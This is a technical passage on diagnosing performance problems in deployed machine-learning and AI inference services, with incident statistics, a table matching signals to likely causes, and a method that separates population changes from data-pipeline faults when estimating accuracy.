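An overload is often easy to recognise. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. About 60% began in the software that executes the models, mostly as timeouts or exhausted resources. Automatic alerts caught 74% of all the incidents before customers reported them. But every incident came with an error code, so these figures are of little use for judging servers that return wrong answers without an error code. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) also covers invalid outputs, which made up 14.5% of its incidents and were hard to detect. People reported 38% of all the incidents in that study.

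The table gives the most likely cause of some common patterns. "Evidence" means that a reported incident or experiment showed the main signal in the row. None of these sources recorded all four signals, so the other entries in those rows are inferences. The frozen set consists of prepared inputs that enter after the data pipeline.

| Abstention or refusal | Input drift | Latency | Frozen set | Likeliest cause | Next check | Basis |
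|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Strongest in some groups | Steady | Unchanged | Changed population | Count inputs by source, label a random sample | Evidence (Wong and colleagues) |
| Changes | Sudden, in all groups | Steady | Unchanged | Fault in the data pipeline | Missing values, update times, recent pipeline changes | Evidence (Leest and colleagues) |
| Jumps | None | Any | Changes on every replay | New model, threshold or prompt | Compare versions, undo the latest change | Evidence (Weidener and colleagues) |
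| Steady, unless timeouts count | None | Rises | Same answers, but slower | Overload | Traffic, queues and timeouts | Evidence (Ranganathan and colleagues) |
| Steady | None | Steady | Different answers change each time | Fault on some servers | Replay the set on each server | Evidence (Anthropic, 2025) |
| Steady | None | Falls | Shorter reasoning | Lower reasoning setting | Compare settings, test accuracy | Evidence (Anthropic, 2026) |
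| Rises | Rises | Rises | Same answers, but slower | Longer inputs that overload the servers | Pages or tokens per request | Reasoning |
| Steady | None | Steady | Unchanged | No fault, concept shift, or a fault the set misses | Label a random live sample | Reasoning |

Population changes and pipeline faults are the hardest to tell apart, because neither changes the answers to prepared inputs. In an example from the group discussions, a financial technology company's predictions shifted in every customer group at once because a system that supplied data had an outage. A holiday or sales campaign is more likely to affect groups unevenly. The same company got fewer false alarms by waiting for several signals to move together, such as a feature's share of missing values and the distribution of predictions.

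A map of how data flow through the pipeline also speeds up the search for a cause. One team used such a map to find the filter that had reduced its sample. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a broader, causal map that links the outside world, the model and the pipeline, and is used to trace a shift back to its likely source. Monitoring rarely covers this much, and none of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed covers an entire production system.

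### Testing population changes and data faults together

A population change and a data fault can also happen at the same time. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers listen less, more of them will probably leave. If the pipeline fails to match subscribers to their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros, recorded activity also falls, but this does not make more of them leave.

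Methods that estimate accuracy without labels often assume one of these explanations. Importance weighting assumes a population change and gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the live data. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes a data fault and pairs live inputs with labelled examples, keeping the old labels. The table shows each method's average error in estimating F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

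| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening habits | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching of records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changed, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best estimate of the three.

Leest and colleagues instead reproduce both changes on labelled reference data. They first use pipeline records, such as the share of failed lookups, to recreate each known fault. They then weight the examples to match the live population, using only features that the faults left intact. Finally, they run the model on this data to estimate its current accuracy, and run it again with one fault removed to estimate how much repairing that fault would improve accuracy.

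Suppose the insurer's classifier also uses policy details from a database. The lookup now fails for 40% of documents, and photographs have risen from 10% to 30% of incoming documents. On the calibration data, the classifier gets 97% of scans and 92% of photographs right with the policy details, and 95% and 72% without them. Its estimated accuracy is now 92.5%, down from 96.5% at launch. Restoring the lookup would raise the estimate to 95.5%, recovering three of the four lost points. With the old share of photographs, the estimated gain would be only 1.5 points.

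The researchers tested the method on 12 public datasets and on three tasks: predicting subscriber loss, taxi journey times and loan defaults. They tested it on existing population differences and on six kinds of fault that they added, including missing values, outdated records and changed codes. With missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy on the 12 datasets was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. On the subscriber data, the corresponding errors were 3.0, 4.9 and 13.5 points.

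The combined method was usually the best, but assuming no change was slightly more accurate for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing values. Matching the live population reduced the average error in the estimated repair gain in every combination of dataset, fault type and measure.

The conditions in these experiments favoured the method. The researchers simulated the faults, and in the main tests the method had information about all of them. Its errors were larger when four faults occurred together and it had information about only some. Nobody has yet tested the method in a live deployment.

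A twelve-week simulation with the subscriber data shows how the estimates could guide repairs. In week 6, many customer profile lookups failed, but fixing them would have helped little. Correcting a changed payment code would have helped most. In week 12, replacing outdated listening records would have lowered F1, because the model would have missed more of the departing subscribers.

The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The fall was already present in the original data, and its cause is unknown. Weighting relies on subscribers with the same recorded features remaining equally likely to leave, so it cannot reproduce a sudden rise in departures among them.
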